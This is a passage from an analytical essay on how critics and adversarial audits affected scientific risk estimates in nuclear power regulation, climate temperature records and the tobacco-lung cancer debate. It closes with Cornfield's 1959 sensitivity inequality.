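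The accident is weaker evidence about the study's headline number, one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had by then run for about 500 reactor-years. The chance of a melt in that time was about 2.5% at the headline rate and about 12% at the upper end of the study's stated range. That is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but one partial melt isn't enough to be sure. Still, opponents could now point to a wrecked reactor just after the NRC had disowned the study's main risk figure.

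### Sternglass, Gofman and Tamplin

The critics did worse at estimating the harm done by a given dose of radiation. In 1969 Ernest Sternglass, a radiation physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed about 400,000 American infants and fetuses. Infant mortality had fallen steadily from 1935 to 1950 and then more slowly. Sternglass extended the earlier trend and attributed the deaths above it to fallout. But the decline could have slowed for other reasons, such as the gains from new antibiotics running out, and his method did not separate their effects from those of fallout. He later made similar claims about nuclear plants. He said that the Three Mile Island accident had killed hundreds of infants, but Pennsylvania's health department found no evidence for this in the records.

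The AEC's Livermore laboratory had Arthur Tamplin, one of its scientists, check the fallout claim. He put the deaths at no more than about 4,000, a hundredth of Sternglass's figure. AEC officials wanted him to publish the rebuttal without his own estimate, and he refused. Sternglass's bad claim led to a better estimate, but only because an insider insisted on publishing it.

Tamplin and his Livermore colleague John Gofman then challenged the official limit on the public's average radiation exposure from man-made sources other than medicine, which was 0.17 rem a year. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and Americans receive about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.) They calculated that if everyone in the country received 0.17 rem a year from these man-made sources, 32,000 more people would die of cancer each year. The AEC replied that nuclear plants exposed the public to far less than that.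 Both statements could be true, because Gofman and Tamplin had calculated the effect of the exposure the rules allowed, while the AEC was describing actual exposure.

In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that such exposure would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Its best estimate was about a fifth of Gofman and Tamplin's, but like them it favored lowering the limit, which it found unnecessarily high. The AEC had already proposed, in 1971, to hold doses near reactors to a few thousandths of a rem a year.

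Later evidence supports the two dissenters more than the committee. The Academies' 2006 review, known as BEIR VII, implies about 570 cancer deaths among 100,000 people who each receive 10 rem. At that rate, a dose of 0.17 rem to each of the 203 million Americans of 1970 would cause nearly 20,000 deaths for each year of exposure. By that standard, Gofman and Tamplin's figure was about 60% too high, and the committee's was more than two-thirds too low.

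### The linear no-threshold model

All these calculations use the linear no-threshold model, in which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose. Under this model, a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the extra risk, and no dose above zero is entirely safe. The model resembles the one-hit model for chemicals.

Nobody can check the model directly at low doses. If a million people each receive 0.1 rem, the model predicts 57 extra cancer deaths, based on the BEIR VII figure. About 200,000 of these people will die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 400. To detect the effect with reasonable confidence, researchers would need around 200 million exposed people and perfect knowledge of how many would have died of cancer without the exposure. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then Oak Ridge's director, coined the term "trans-science"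 for questions like this, which one can state scientifically but science may be unable to answer.

The case for the model starts with survivors of the atomic bombs, among whom cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, the argument is largely biological. A single track of radiation can damage DNA, and cells do not always repair the damage correctly. A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, with no sign that the effect per unit of dose was smaller at low doses.

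Opponents of the model reply that cells adapt to small doses, that the same dose does less harm when spread over time, and that estimates at very low doses are too uncertain to rule out the possibility of no harm. Some go further and argue that a little radiation is good for people. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions asking it to abandon the model. They also asked it to double the annual limit for workers from 5 to 10 rem, raise the public's limit to the same level and end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The NRC refused in 2021, saying that no authoritative scientific body supported basing regulation on the idea that small doses are beneficial.

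The choice of model matters most when many people receive very small doses. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* compares estimates of deaths from Chernobyl. A common figure of 4,000 covers only the most contaminated areas. Lisbeth Gronlund of the UCS included the whole exposed population and estimated at least 27,000 cancer deaths. A 2007 Russian publication put the toll at 985,000, partly by assuming that the accident had caused every death among the cleanup workers. Gronlund's figure is reasonable if the linear model is right, but the Russian figure is unreasonable under either model.

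### The pressure to drop the model

The latest pressure to lower the estimate comes from the White House. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, a rule based on it. The rule requires plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive materials to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. Trump also told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead, below which users would not have to reduce doses further.

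The 2026 proposal keeps the linear model. The NRC found no scientific consensus on a safe threshold and no suitable alternative to the model. It also concluded that the evidence did not support relying on fixed limits alone, but it still proposed to drop ALARA and require specific protective measures as doses approach the limits. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), industry's main complaint was that "reasonable" is subjective and had led to demands that safety did not justify. The NRC largely agreed, noting that some companies were spending far more to avoid a given dose than its guidance recommends.

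The basic dose limits would stay the same, but Pappas (2026) points out in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people near nuclear facilities could still receive higher doses than they do now. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the proposal would also raise the dose limits for radioactive discharges. The NRC says companies may keep their existing programmes.

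The public could comment on the proposed rule until 31 August. McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press that in July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months, and that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. By early December 2026 the NRC had not issued the final rule. As with the EPA's greenhouse-gas finding, the pressure has so far changed the policy much more than the scientific estimate.

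### Building costs and what insiders already knew

If the anti-nuclear movement made reactors unaffordable, as people often say, that would not show that it made the risk estimates worse, since an accurate estimate can justify an expensive pump and a campaign can delay a plant without affecting anyone's estimate. The evidence on costs is also mixed. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost by 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The NRC expects dropping ALARA and making the proposal's other changes to save industry about $9.5 million a year. If all of that went to the country's 94 or so power reactors, each would save about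 $100,000 a year, a tiny fraction of its running costs.

Internal reviewers had already found a good deal without the movement. The AEC's advisory committee pressed it about core melting in 1966, years before the UCS existed, and the AEC's own contractors ran the Idaho test. The Reactor Safety Study found that at one of the two plants it examined, the failure of certain valves could release radiation outside the containment building, and the NRC later required plants to test such valves. But the AEC had kept licensing plants after hearing its engineers' doubts about core cooling, and without the citizens' groups it probably would not have answered those doubts in public so soon. The movement's main technical contribution was probably to get known doubts on the record.

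The NRC is now changing both channels that served this purpose. Under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), most contested hearings should finish in about a year. They will begin once the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, even if its staff have not completed their technical review. That may reveal errors earlier, but critics may also have to question engineers who have not finished their work.

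A second rule, published in November, limits the advisory committee mainly to new or safety-significant issues. The committee will no longer start its own general reviews without the NRC's approval or automatically examine licence renewals, according to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change. Newsroom America reports in *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that the committee's chairman supports the rule. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections lead the NRC to withdraw it.

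## Hostile auditing of published data: climate records

Critics of nuclear power got some of their best material by questioning engineers under oath. There were no such hearings for climate science, but from the early 2000s its critics could download much of the data behind the main results and redo the calculations. Most suspected that scientists had exaggerated the warming, so they looked hardest for errors that overstated it. Even so, some found real errors.

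### How centring shaped the hockey stick

In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes estimated Northern Hemisphere temperatures back to 1400, and in 1999 they extended the estimate back to 1000. Thermometer records cover only about 150 years, so they relied on proxies, which are natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores that vary with the climate. Their graph showed temperatures falling slowly, then rising steeply in the twentieth century, and people called it the hockey stick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, featured it in its 2001 report.

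Many of the proxies were North American tree-ring series, 70 of which went back to 1400. To keep these series from outweighing the other proxies, Mann's team condensed them with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of series that captures the most variation (the first component), then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation (the second), and so on.

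Variation here means squared distance from an average. Analysts normally subtract each series' average over the whole period, in this case 1400 to 1980, but Mann's team subtracted the average for 1902 to 1980 only. Stephen McIntyre, who worked in mineral exploration, and the economist Ross McKitrick found this step in the team's computer code. In *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005), they explained why it mattered.

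Suppose two invented series have the same random noise, with a variance of 1. The first has no trend, while the second jumps by 1.5 units in 1902 and stays there. Analysts usually centre a series by subtracting its full-period average, in which case the jump raises the second series' variance to about 1.26. If they subtract the 1902–1980 average instead, five centuries of data lie around 1.5 units from zero, and the apparent variance is about 2.94. Principal component analysis gives the most weight to the series with the most apparent variance, so it gives much more weight to the second series, which is shaped like a hockey stick.

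McIntyre and McKitrick tested the procedure on 10,000 sets of random series that had no trend but were as persistent from year to year as real tree rings. The first component had a hockey-stick shape more than 99% of the time, compared with 15.3% under ordinary centring. In the real data, the procedure gave one site over 390 times the weight of another, and 15 sites with bristlecone and foxtail pines accounted for 93% of the variance in the first component. Some researchers doubted that the growth of these pines reliably tracked temperature.

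Mann rejected McIntyre and McKitrick's argument in a blog post, *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005). But Huybers reproduced their statistical results in *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”* (2005) and then raised further questions.

The random-series test proves that the procedure can create a hockey stick from random data, but not that it created the one in the real reconstruction. Finding out required redoing the whole reconstruction without the fault, which Wahl and Ammann (2007) did in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*.

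Wahl and Ammann found that the dispute depended partly on how many principal components to keep. If the analyst first puts all the series on a common scale, ordinary centring moves the hockey-stick pattern only from the first component to the second. McIntyre and McKitrick had not rescaled the series, which pushed the pattern down to the fourth, so keeping only two components discards it. Wahl and Ammann also got a hockey stick without principal component analysis. They concluded that the criticisms justified raising the temperature estimates for the first half of the fifteenth century by about 0.05 to 0.10°C.

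In 2003, McIntyre and McKitrick published an alternative temperature reconstruction in which the fifteenth century was warmer than the twentieth. It failed a standard check, in which analysts predict the temperatures of 1854–1901 using a model that was not fitted to them. A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0 is no better than assuming a constant average. In Wahl and Ammann's reproduction, the alternative scored −0.57 for the version covering the early fifteenth century and −2.71 for the one covering the late fifteenth.

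The objection to the pines was stronger than the objection to the centring. When Wahl and Ammann dropped the pines along with a disputed tree-ring series from Quebec, the early-fifteenth-century reconstruction also scored below zero. They took the worse scores without the pines as evidence that the pines carry real climate information. They may be right, but the result also means that the evidence for those decades depended on a handful of sites.

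A National Research Council committee that reviewed the field for the US Congress drew a similar distinction in *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006). It advised against the centring method but found that the method had little effect on the hemispheric average. It was more concerned that reconstructions relied heavily on trees from one region for the period before the sixteenth century, and it concluded that researchers had underestimated their uncertainties. It had high confidence that recent decades were the warmest in 400 years, but called it only "plausible" that they were the warmest in a thousand. It had even less confidence in Mann's claim that 1998 was probably the warmest year of the millennium.

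Meanwhile, other specialists had found a potentially larger problem through ordinary research rather than a campaign. According to the committee, their studies indicated that past temperatures may have varied about twice as much as earlier work had suggested.

Later reconstructions use far more data. *A global multiproxy database for temperature reconstructions of the Common Era* (Emile-Geay, McKay and colleagues, 2017) describes a database of 692 records from 648 places, built by PAGES 2k, an international consortium of climate researchers. The consortium dropped 177 records that it had used before. It excluded 124 of these, all tree-ring series in which growth fell as temperature rose, because lack of moisture had probably limited the trees' growth.

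*Consistent multidecadal variability in global temperature reconstructions and simulations* (PAGES 2k Consortium, 2019) applied seven statistical methods to the database and found that the fastest warming over periods of 20 years or more came in the second half of the twentieth century. *No evidence for globally coherent warm and cold periods*, by Neukom, Steiger and colleagues, used six methods and found that the warmest half-century of the past 2,000 years fell in the twentieth century for more than 98% of the globe. These results don't justify the centring method, but they make it very unlikely that the method created the modern warming.

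### Weather stations in bad places

In 2007 Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman who runs a blog critical of climate science, began recruiting volunteers to photograph official US weather stations. They found thermometers beside car parks, air conditioners and buildings, which can distort their readings. Fall and colleagues (2011), a team that included Watts, used the survey's ratings of 1,007 of the network's 1,221 stations. Only about 8% of those rated were in the best two of five siting classes.

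A badly placed thermometer can give an accurate warming trend. One that reads 2°C too high in both 1950 and 2000 still shows the right amount of warming between those years. The trend goes wrong if the surroundings or the instrument change in between.

Fall and colleagues found that poorly placed stations overstated the warming of daily low temperatures and understated the warming of daily highs. The two errors were about the same size, so the trend in average temperature was nearly identical at good and bad stations. The survey did reveal a problem with the measured gap between daily highs and lows, which had appeared to shrink over the century but showed no such trend at the best-placed stations.

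In 2010, government scientists using an early version of Watts's ratings had reached much the same conclusion about average temperatures. Their agency had also started building a new network of carefully placed stations before his survey began. Watts wasn't persuaded, and in 2012 he released a draft paper claiming that bad siting and faulty adjustments had doubled the recent warming reported for the US. Critics pointed out that the paper did not account for changes in the time of day when observers took readings, and McIntyre, a co-author, conceded the problem.

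Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, shared many of these doubts. In 2004 he publicly endorsed McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism of the hockey stick. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to reconstruct land temperatures from scratch. Its initial funding was about 620,000 dollars. The largest private contribution to that sum, 150,000 dollars, came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who had also funded groups opposed to climate regulation.

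Muller's team used records from more than 36,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used. Unlike those groups, it cut a record in two wherever the station had moved or the record had a gap, and treated the pieces as separate stations, so it did not have to estimate how much a move had altered the readings. In October 2011 the team reported that land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, in close agreement with existing estimates, and that poor station quality had not biased the result.

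That March, Watts had promised to accept whatever Muller found, but he now objected that the team had publicized its results before peer review and had analysed sixty years of data when his survey was valid for only about thirty. Muller called himself a converted sceptic in a *New York Times* article in July 2012 and said that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

Muller's change of mind is weak evidence about the cause of the warming, because he relied largely on matching the temperature curve to volcanic eruptions and carbon dioxide. Other scientists had better evidence for the same conclusion. His temperature record is stronger evidence of the warming itself, because he had doubted earlier records, took money from people who might have welcomed a different answer, and published his data and code.

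### The Himalayan glaciers and 2035

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC warned that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. This was wrong by centuries for the larger glaciers. The IPCC had taken the date from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article based on an interview with an Indian glaciologist. A digit swap may also have contributed to the error, because a 1996 paper had projected that glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink greatly by 2350.

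Experts caught this error. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on another part of the assessment, said he had warned colleagues in 2006, too late for them to change the text. In late 2009 the Canadian geographer Graham Cogley traced the date through its sources. Around the same time, the Indian government published a paper disputing claims of unusually fast melting. The IPCC's chairman dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

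Opponents of climate policy made the mistake widely known, though they did not find it. It was in the direction they had warned about, and it had survived two rounds of expert review even though some reviewers had questioned the passage. It had little effect on the overall assessment, because the date appeared in a regional chapter and not in the summary for governments, and the IPCC's projections of sea-level rise did not depend on it. A large regional assessment in 2019 projected that about a third of the region's glacier ice would be gone by 2100 even if countries held global warming to 1.5°C.

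The main consequence was a change in the IPCC's procedures. In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review them. Its committee reported in August that IPCC authors had sometimes expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence. It recommended that review editors make sure authors respond to serious objections, that authors take more care with sources outside scientific journals and give numerical probabilities only where there is enough evidence, and that the IPCC adopt a conflict-of-interest policy. The IPCC adopted most of these recommendations over the next two years, along with a formal procedure for correcting errors.

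### Six days with a paper on ocean heat

The clearest success for an outside critic began on 31 October 2018, when Laure Resplandy and colleagues published a new estimate of ocean warming in *Nature*. As water warms, it holds less gas, so the ocean releases oxygen and carbon dioxide. The team used precise measurements of both gases in the air to calculate that the ocean had taken up (1.33 ± 0.20) × 10²² joules of heat a year from 1991 to 2016. News reports said the ocean was absorbing about 60% more heat than scientists had thought.

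Nic Lewis, a retired British financier who studies how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, recalculated the key trend from the paper's figures and got a result about a quarter lower. He also thought the stated uncertainty was far too small. He published his analysis on 6 November on the blog of the climate scientist Judith Curry. Eight days later Ralph Keeling, one of the paper's authors, publicly acknowledged the problem and thanked him.

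The team had treated some systematic errors as random. Averaging many measurements reduces random error. If the measurement for each of 25 years has a random error of 1 unit, the error in the average is 0.2. But if an instrument reads 1 unit too high every year, the average is still 1 unit too high. An instrument that drifts steadily also creates a false trend, which averaging does not remove.

*Nature* retracted the paper in September 2019. The team published a corrected version elsewhere, with an estimate of 1.29 ± 0.79. The central figure fell by only 3%, partly because the team also changed another assumption in a way that raised it, but the uncertainty roughly quadrupled. The original range, 1.13 to 1.53, was well above the older estimate of about 0.8. The new range, 0.50 to 2.08, includes that estimate, so the study no longer gives much reason to revise it. The main evidence for ocean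 warming comes from thermometers in the ocean and did not depend on the paper.

### Auditing the contrarian papers

Mainstream researchers have also audited their opponents. Benestad and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from mistakes in climate research*, tried to reproduce 38 papers that disputed some part of the mainstream view. They rewrote the analyses as open-source code so that anyone could run them and change the assumptions.

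They reported faults in all 38 papers, most commonly the omission of relevant information. One paper, for example, explained Greenland's temperatures over the past 4,000 years by natural cycles linked to the moon and the sun, but left out about 6,000 years of earlier ice-core data that the cycles did not fit. Other papers fitted flexible curves without testing them on new data, used unsuitable statistics or got the physics wrong. Some assumed that if the sun affects the climate, carbon dioxide does not. The papers also contradicted one another, so together they did not provide an alternative explanation of the warming.

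Opponents chose the sample, which is the obvious objection to the study. Benestad and colleagues picked papers that were already controversial, and two members of the team wrote for Skeptical Science, a website devoted to rebutting climate sceptics. The team acknowledged that the sample was not random. They also had no comparison group of 38 mainstream papers tested in the same way, and Mann's 1998 paper would have shown some faults too. The study is good evidence that these papers have serious faults, but it can't show how much more often contrarian papers fail than others do.

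A better comparison comes from a single record that both sides used. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, who doubt the more alarming projections, calculate temperatures in the lower atmosphere from satellite data. For years their record showed little warming. In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz, who produce a rival record, found an error in how Christy and Spencer corrected for drift in the satellites' orbits, which changes the time of day at which the satellites take measurements. Fixing it raised the warming trend from about 0.09 to about 0.12°C per decade. Christy and Spencer accepted the correction, which was proportionally much larger than any McIntyre or Watts had achieved for average temperatures.

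### The Energy Department's Climate Working Group

In 2025 several of the auditors wrote an official assessment. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary and a former head of an oil-services company, picked five scientists and economists that spring: Christy, Spencer, Curry, McKitrick and the physicist Steven Koonin. They had about two months to write a draft, and the department published their report on 29 July, as the EPA announced its plan to rescind the endangerment finding.

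The group accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term increase, and that warming will do less economic damage than people commonly believe.

More than 85 scientists responded on 2 September with a critique of about 450 pages. According to Dessler (2026), *The Fix Is Still In*, its main charges were that the group had quoted the literature selectively, left out contrary results and made simple errors because it did not understand the science. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, complained that the group had used a graph from the supplement to one of his papers to suggest that older models overestimated warming. The paper's main finding was that most of those models had predicted the warming well.

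The group had some sound points, but other people had made them first. For example, it criticized researchers for treating a scenario with very high emissions as the expected future, which Hausfather himself had done in *Nature* in 2020. The IPCC had also declined in 2021 to take the hottest models at face value.

Dessler, who helped organize the critique, calls the report fossil-fuel propaganda, so he is not neutral. The National Academies' 2025 review, which reaffirmed the evidence of harm, carries more weight. The Academies announced the review in August, paid for it themselves and finished it on 17 September, about six weeks later. The opponents' rushed report had prompted this mainstream assessment, which was unusually fast.

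The group never officially answered the critique. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had challenged the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, sued in August 2025, arguing that the department had broken a law requiring federal advisory committees to be balanced and to work in the open. Wright dissolved the group in early September, and the court ruled against the department in January 2026. Dessler wrote in November that one of the authors had told him of a revised report that responds to the criticisms. He said scientists would regard it as a sham unless the authors answered the objections point by point, as they would in ordinary peer review.

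Officials have continued to use the original report. Aton and Waldman (2026), in *Florida DOGE embraces Trump's disputed climate report*, reported that the state government cited it in February to question the "so-called climate crisis" while seeking to curb local spending. In August, climate scientists wrote in a RealClimate post, *Koonin's Temperature of the LOL Stratosphere* (2026), that a new paper undermined more of the group's claims.

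The endangerment finding remains rescinded. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), by a blogger who supports the repeal, dates the first court challenge to 18 February. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that a coalition including Massachusetts and California filed a challenge on 19 March, and that the case was still pending on 19 November. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), a post on Watts's own blog, reports that six months after the first filing the court had not set a timetable for arguments on the substance.

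In a motion quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), the challengers say that the EPA used the working group's draft in its proposal to argue that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile, then replaced the draft in the final rule with a new analysis based on data and methods it had not previously disclosed. They want the EPA to redo that part. Menton considers the complaint trivial and a way to delay the case.

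### How far the estimates moved

All four audits of mainstream work concerned real faults, and opponents found three of them.

| Result | Who found the fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey stick | McIntyre and McKitrick | Early fifteenth century 0.05–0.10°C warmer |
| US weather stations | Watts and volunteers | Trend in daily range changed; average trend almost unchanged |
| Himalayan glaciers | Glaciologists | IPCC withdrew the 2035 date |
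| Ocean heat uptake | Lewis | Central estimate down 3%; uncertainty about four times larger |

None of these corrections changed the estimate of how much the world has warmed by a large amount. The hockey-stick correction is between a twelfth and a sixth of the twentieth century's warming of about 0.6°C, and it applies to only fifty years of the record. The critics did more to correct the uncertainty ranges in the ocean study and in the reconstructions of temperatures before 1600. This improved the assessment, because an assessment with the right central figure but too narrow a range is badly calibrated.

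Data sharing improved considerably. Mann published his computer code in 2005 after a congressional committee chairman demanded it. In 2011 Britain's information commissioner ordered the University of East Anglia to release weather-station records that it had refused to give an outside physicist. Leaked emails from the university's researchers had caused a scandal two years earlier. The PAGES 2k consortium now requires every record in its database to be public. Emile-Geay and colleagues report that this rule led to the release of data for 49 previously unreleased records, but also forced the consortium to reject some otherwise suitable ones. In *Global mean temperature reconstructions over the Common Era*, Neukom (2019) posted the input data and results for the consortium's seven-method study.

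The critics probably made climate scientists share data and code sooner. The National Research Council's committee took up their complaint when it said that full access to published data benefits all research. Some of the sharing would have happened anyway. Tree-ring researchers had run a public data bank since 1974, and scientists in many uncontroversial fields also began sharing more data and code.

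Openness also makes errors easier to fix when no opponent is involved. McKay and Kaufman (2014), in *An extended Arctic proxy temperature database for the past 2,000 years*, corrected the consortium's own Arctic reconstruction, which had used one lake record upside down and misdated another by 50 years. These corrections and other revisions to the data increased the estimated cooling before the twentieth century from 0.29 to 0.47°C per thousand years. This change was larger than the one that followed years of argument over the hockey stick, although it concerns only the Arctic.

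## Paying for doubt: the tobacco industry and the evidence on smoking

McIntyre and Lewis looked for errors in published climate research and sometimes found them. The American cigarette manufacturers paid for research, publicity and legal advice for more than forty years, mainly to keep open the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer. Lawsuits and leaks later put millions of pages of their internal papers into public archives, so their intentions are unusually well documented. But some scientists who doubted the link raised serious objections, and the answer to one of those objections became a standard statistical tool.

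### The Frank Statement and the committee it announced

By late 1953 several studies had found far more smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients, and researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The firm then ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee for the industry, one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics (*Tobacco Industry Research Committee*).

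The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *Jan. 4, 1954*, a page in an archive of industry documents, reproduces the text. The sponsors wrote that authorities disagreed about what causes lung cancer and that "there is no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", under a respected scientific director and an advisory board with no stake in the industry.

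The sentence about proof was defensible in January 1954, because nobody had yet published a large study that recorded people's smoking first and then tracked who died. Two such studies appeared later that year, but the industry continued for decades to deny that there was proof.

The committee appointed a board of scientists, who awarded grants to researchers at universities and hospitals. Much of the money went to general work on cancer and heredity, which could be good science without testing whether cigarettes were dangerous. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of leaked company papers, found that lawyers helped select outside projects and that scientific merit played little part in the choice. Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, wrote in a July 1963 memo that the industry had conceived the committee as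 a public relations gesture and that it had worked as one. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes the memo as a leaked document.

The best-known document, a 1969 proposal written for Brown & Williamson, includes the line "Doubt is our product" and presents doubt as the most effective way to compete with the facts in the public's mind (quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*). It proposed cigarette advertisements that would argue against the health warnings. These were meant to change what smokers believed and had little to do with persuading scientists. In a 1972 memo, also quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the policy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

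### Fisher's gene and Berkson's suspicions

R. A. Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, objected in 1957 and 1958 that the studies could not separate the effect of smoking from the effect of being the sort of person who smokes. He had spent his career teaching random assignment, and nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke. He suggested that some genes might make people want cigarettes and also make them prone to lung cancer, in which case smokers would get more lung cancer even if the smoke were harmless.

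In Fisher's twin data, 51% of fraternal pairs had clearly different smoking habits, compared with 24% of identical pairs (Schield, 1999, *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*). Identical twins share all their genes, so this suggested that genes influence smoking, but it did not show that the same genes cause cancer. Fisher also pointed out that in an early British study, lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than other patients to say they inhaled. That was a fair puzzle, although later, larger studies found more lung cancer among smokers who inhaled.

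He was a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers. The money is a reason to check his arguments closely, but they were consistent with what he had always said about experiments, and he would probably have made them without being paid.

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, worried that the people who took part in the studies were not representative. If people who are already ill tend to refuse, and ill nonsmokers refuse more often than ill smokers, the remaining nonsmokers will be unusually healthy, and smoking will look deadly even if it were not. Korteweg (1956) also examined selection in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, though he thought the evidence against smoking was very strong. This bias should fade as the volunteers age and fall ill, but the excess of lung cancer among smokers did not.

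Berkson also suspected that something might be wrong with the studies because they linked smoking to deaths from so many different diseases. He found it hard to believe that smoke could have so many unrelated effects. He preferred to compare the differences between smokers' and nonsmokers' death rates, which can make heart disease look like a larger problem than lung cancer. Suppose lung cancer kills 1 in 10,000 nonsmokers and 10 in 10,000 smokers each year, while heart disease kills 50 in 10,000 nonsmokers and 70 in 10,000 smokers. For every 10,000 smokers, there are then 9 extra deaths from lung cancer and 20 from heart disease.

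### Cornfield's answer

Jerome Cornfield, a government statistician, answered these objections with Haenszel and four other colleagues in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009). They argued that ratios are a better guide than differences to whether a link is causal. In the invented example, the ratio is 10 for lung cancer and 1.4 for heart disease. A fairly modest hidden difference between smokers and nonsmokers could produce the heart disease ratio, but it would take an enormous one to produce the lung cancer ratio.

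An appendix to the paper makes "enormous" precise. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that a hidden factor, X, raises a person's risk of lung cancer from *b* to *a*. Let *p₁* be the share of smokers who have X and *p₀* the share of nonsmokers. Then:

risk ratio = [*b* + *p₁*(*a* − *b*)] / [*b* + *p₀*(*a* − *b*)]

If nobody without X gets lung cancer, *b* is zero and the ratio is *p₁*/*p₀*. A larger *b*, with the same gap between *a* and *b*, adds an equal amount to the top and bottom and brings the ratio closer to 1. So the ratio cannot exceed *p₁*/*p₀*. If smokers have nine times the risk of nonsmokers and X explains all of it, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

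Nine is the minimum, and it applies only if X causes every case. The table shows how the requirement rises when X has a weaker effect, assuming that 5% of nonsmokers have X.

| Effect of X on lung cancer risk | Share of smokers who must have X |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets lung cancer without X | 45% |
| Multiplies the risk by 100 | 53% |
| Multiplies the risk by 20 | 87% |
| Multiplies the risk by 10 | 134%, which is impossible |

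Fisher's twin data came nowhere near meeting this requirement. His figures of 51% and 24% describe how often twins differ, so it is a mistake to compare their ratio of about two with the required nine, as people sometimes do. He had no estimate of how common a gene is among smokers. According to Schield, he never replied.

A larger study soon gave nearly the same ratio. E. Cuyler Hammond of the American Cancer Society, one of Cornfield's co-authors, matched 36,975 men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day with similar nonsmokers. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that only the smoker died of lung cancer in 110 pairs and only the nonsmoker did in 12, a ratio of 9.17. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) puts the 95% confidence interval at 5.04 to 18.28, so even after allowing for chance, the gene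 would have to be about five times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

Fisher was partly right. Geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and, separately, lung cancer. Zhang and Small report that two copies multiply the odds of lung cancer by about 1.7 at a given level of smoking. Even if every smoker had two copies and every nonsmoker had none, the variants would make smokers' odds only about 1.7 times as high, and smoking would still have to account for a more than fivefold increase.

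The inequality does not prove that X doesn't exist, so Cornfield and colleagues' argument also depended on their judgement that nobody had found or even suggested a factor so closely tied to smoking. They also relied on evidence that people who gave up smoking had lower lung cancer rates than those who continued, though quitting does not change anyone's genes, and that lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, too quickly for a change in heredity to explain.

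### How the inequality became a tool

Before 1959 a critic could dismiss any study of this kind by saying that some hidden factor might explain the result. Afterwards the critic also had to say how strong that factor would need to be. Statisticians call working out that strength sensitivity analysis, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes the smoking paper as its first and arguably most successful use.

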